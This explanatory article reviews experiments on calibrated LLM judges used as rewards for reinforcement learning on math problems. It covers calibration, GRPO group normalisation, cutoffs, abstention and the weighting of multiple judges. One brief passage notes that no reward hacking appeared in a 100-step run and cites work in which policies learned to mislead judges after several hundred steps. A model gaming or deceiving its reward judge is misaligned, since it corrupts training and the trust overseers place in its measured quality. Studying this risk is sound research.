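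The comparison judge is Qwen3.8-27B itself, with the same prompt. The researchers read its answer from the token probabilities of the option letters, then applied the same averaging and fitted the same formula to the same 1,024 answers. The fit gave a = 0.72 and b = −0.80, so an average of 0.88 becomes 0.65. Both judges therefore gave corrected probabilities, and no run used bare verdicts, so the experiment compares better calibration with worse.

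### Four rewards for one small model

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. One run used a random reward of 0 or 1, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Another run based the reward on the answer key. The researchers tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, with four answers per problem.

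| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The calibrated judge, which never sees the reference answers, trained the policy about as well as the answer key did and 4.0 points better than the random reward. Such a judge can therefore replace the answer key on these problems.

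The comparison does not show which judge is better. The policy trained with the calibrated judge finished 1.3 points ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.16). Halfway through training it was behind, at 73.9% against 74.8% for the policy trained with the token-probability judge, and retesting that halfway version changed its score by about a point. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 points, so detecting a true difference of 1.3 points 80% of the time would take roughly four times as much test data, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

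The policies trained with the calibrated judge and with the answer key both learned to write longer solutions, while the one trained with the token-probability judge didn't. This suggests that the policies learned different things from the two judges.

Even a clear win for the calibrated judge wouldn't have shown that calibration caused it, because that judge also ranked answers better. In groups with only one correct answer, it gave that answer the highest reward 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge. A cleaner test would use one judge with and without the correction, but for this judge the correction hardly changes the training signal. For example, two answers with averages of 0.90 and 0.20 get rewards of 0.85 and 0.12, so the gap only grows from 0.70 to 0.73.

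### Calibration while the policy changes

The researchers also checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against the answer key. The calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074 on its policy's answers, compared with 0.141 for the token-probability judge.

The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the uncalibrated judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. The likely reason is that the correction was fitted to mostly wrong answers, which tends to make a formula undervalue answers when most of them are right. Only 36% of the 1,024 answers used for the correction were right, while the untrained policy already got at least half its attempts right on more than two thirds of the training problems.

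The gap between reward and accuracy didn't grow during training, and the researchers found no reward hacking. But the run lasted only 100 steps. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200, and some of their policies learned to mislead judges only after several hundred.

### Why GRPO makes little use of calibration

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, a judge that undervalues all eight answers by 0.1 doesn't change the update. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall scale of the rewards, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out that division so that the size of the differences would affect the update. Calibration was therefore more likely to affect the results of their experiment than it would be with standard GRPO.

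In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Even a perfect judge of correctness provides no training signal in such groups, so the better judge had little to contribute there. In the other groups, the judge mainly has to rank right answers above wrong ones.

Errors that vary from answer to answer don't cancel. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that they can reverse the direction of an update when they are about as large as the distance between an answer's true score and the group average. An error of 0.1 matters little for an answer whose true score is 0.5 above the average, but it can easily push an answer that is only 0.05 above the average below it.

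The group average also discards information that a calibrated reward contains. Suppose seven answers get a reward of 0.05 and the eighth gets 0.25. Training makes the eighth more likely, although the judge gives it a 75% chance of being wrong. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a flaw in GRPO and notes that it is common early in training and on difficult tasks. A developer could refuse to reinforce any answer below 0.5, but only if 0.5 means the same thing throughout training. That might not help, because the least bad attempt may be partly right and worth reinforcing.

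### Overconfidence on hard problems

A second experiment deliberately reinforced such attempts. The researchers took the 1,758 training problems that the base model solved at most three times in eight, and trained new policies on them for 50 steps. To get a signal even from groups with no right answer, they added a second question, which asks the judge for the first step containing an error. Progress is the expected share of steps before that error, and the reward is

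p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × progress,

where p is now the corrected probability that the final answer is right.

This reward raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1% (p = 0.03), while the answer key raised it to 75.3%. The 1.2-point difference between the two isn't significant. Combining the answer key with partial credit for wrong answers gave 75.7%.

The judge was overconfident on these problems. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right, compared with 36% in the calibration data. A fixed correction can't adapt to that drop. If only the share of right answers changed, and the judge's probabilities for right answers and for wrong answers were each distributed as before, a probability of 0.50 should fall to 0.27.

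Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence for the weaker result. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. But much of that 0.41 was deliberate partial credit for progress. Failed attempts averaged about 0.51 on progress, which alone earns 0.26 even if the judge is certain that the answer is wrong.

They propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That would make the probabilities more accurate but might not improve the training signal. The downward shift just described would turn probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 into 0.35 and 0.08, which narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.27. The judge would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to widen the gap.

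All these results come from one training run per reward, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a judge about 15 times its size. They concern mathematical correctness, where every answer is right or wrong, and may not carry over to matters of taste. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks a preferred answer, its corrected probabilities had a squared error of 0.214, almost the same as the token-probability judge's 0.215. The conventional Skywork reward model had a lower error of 0.153.

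### A bare verdict against three graded rewards

A pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) included a bare verdict. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote answers while trying to pass for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judge read them and estimated the probability p that it had written each answer itself. The answers it attributed to itself were more often correct, which gives a reason to train on this otherwise odd question. The researchers turned p into four different rewards and trained two policies on each, one for school mathematics (GSM8K) and one for programming (KodCode).

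| Reward | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on KodCode | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, ln p | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability, p | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Verdict, 1 if p is above one half | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

Gains are in percentage points of accuracy on about 300 questions per subject. The verdict had the smallest mean gain, but it trailed the plain probability by 1.7 points, less than the standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 on each mean gain, and it did better than the probability on programming. The log probability's 6.0-point lead over the verdict is more convincing, though it was the best of four rewards, and picking the best tends to exaggerate its advantage. Each reward was tested with only one training seed.

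The logarithm magnifies differences between answers with low p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to the reward, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.17. This helps when most answers have p below one half and would all get the same verdict. Before training, the average p was 0.32 in mathematics and 0.35 in programming.

In the main experiment, which used the log probability, p was badly calibrated as a probability of being correct. Its calibration error was 0.37 on GSM8K and 0.44 on a set of commonsense questions, yet accuracy rose by 13.0 and 12.4 points. On KodCode the error was only 0.09, and accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The subjects differ in too many ways for us to conclude that poor calibration helps, but a graded reward clearly doesn't need good calibration to be useful within a group.

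Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Their judges checked answers against a reference, and the reward was either the verdict or its token probability. They tried two judges with three training algorithms, for six comparisons per subject area. In mathematics the results were close, with the verdict doing slightly better in five of the six. The researchers suggest that the judge was nearly always very confident there, so the two rewards were almost the same. On exam questions from many other subjects, the probability did better in four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and worse in two, by 0.1 and 1.5 points.

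A finer rating scale can help even when its judgements are less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies using rubrics, with a judge either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, but they produced fewer ties.

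### Comparing answers to different prompts

Errors that cancel within a group matter when a developer compares answers to different prompts, for example to keep the best part of a dataset for further training. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 0.90 and 0.80, and the answers to another score 0.60 and 0.50. The two highest-scoring answers come from the first prompt. If the judge scored that prompt's answers 0.35 lower, the ranking within each prompt would stay the same, but the top two would be one answer from each prompt.

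In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of such shifts. They used six reward models to select the top 30% of 1,512 rated answers, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average for that prompt, estimated from other answers. This replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random one. The models' average scores for each prompt therefore helped identify which prompts had good answers.

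They also trained reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

A two-parameter correction like the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* can't fix a judge that is too lenient on some prompts. It adjusts every score by the same rule and never changes the order of any two answers, even across prompts. The correction would have to depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several that used each prompt's average score, and none clearly improved on the original scores.

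### Cutoffs and abstaining

A calibrated probability allows a developer to calculate a cutoff from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule:

cutoff = cost of accepting a bad answer / (cost of accepting a bad answer + cost of rejecting a good one).

If accepting a bad medical answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being good is above 0.9. For a brainstorming tool where both mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 0.5. One calibrated judge can be used with either cutoff, while a judge that only gives verdicts has a cutoff built in. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training a predictor without regard to the harm from each mistake and accounting for it afterwards is at least as good for every such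 decision as accounting for it in training. This advantage can disappear when people find probabilities too hard to use, and then it may be better to account for the harm in training.

Poor calibration makes the calculated cutoff wrong. Before correction, when FuturixAI's judge gave a piece of code a probability above 0.9 of being right, the code was right only 74% of the time. With a penalty of 9 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, accepting all of those answers gives an average penalty of 0.26 × 9 = 2.34, while rejecting them all gives 0.74. On a test of following instructions, answers above 0.9 were right 91% of the time, so accepting them gave a slightly lower average penalty than rejecting them.

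A judge can also abstain when it isn't sure and leave the pair to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) set a target for a judge of summaries of agreeing with the human majority on at least 90% of the pairs it did judge. GPT-4 with a confidence cutoff of 0.9, which would suffice for a perfectly calibrated judge, met the target in only 42.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

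Choosing the cutoffs with 500 labelled pairs gave better results. The method starts from a very high cutoff and lowers it while a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement with people stays below 10%. Cheaper models judge first and pass uncertain pairs on to GPT-4. The method met the target in 90.8% of splits but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for the simple cutoff. The guarantee doesn't require the judge's own probabilities to be calibrated, because the labelled pairs show how reliable the judge is above each cutoff. But a judge whose confidence doesn't predict its mistakes well has to abstain more often.

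### Combining judges

Combining several judges also requires knowing how reliable each one is. If their errors are independent and both answers are beforehand equally likely to be better, a judge that is right with probability q should have a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). Suppose one judge that is right 90% of the time picks A and two that are right 60% of the time pick B. The first judge has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so A is better with probability 0.80, although the majority chose B.

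A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B. It is as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time, provided the developer knows about its bias. Li (2026) uses this in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* to argue against keeping only the most accurate judges, and proves that adding a judge never worsens the best possible probability estimate when the judges' reliability is known exactly.

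Li also reports that keeping every judge beat keeping the best five on four benchmarks, with a three-parameter correction fitted to labelled data. Those results are hard to take at face value. On JudgeBench, the full panel was right 73.9% of the time before the correction, yet its loss afterwards was 0.016, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Adjusting one combined score shouldn't improve the results that much unless something other than the judges' votes reveals the answer, for example if the correct option nearly always has the same label in the data. Before the correction, the three most accurate judges beat the full panel, with 80.3% accuracy.

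Judges can also share errors. If the two weaker judges in the example always make the same mistakes, their votes count as only one, and the probability that A is better rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Calibrating each judge separately can't reveal shared errors, so a developer has to compare the judges' errors on the same labelled answers.
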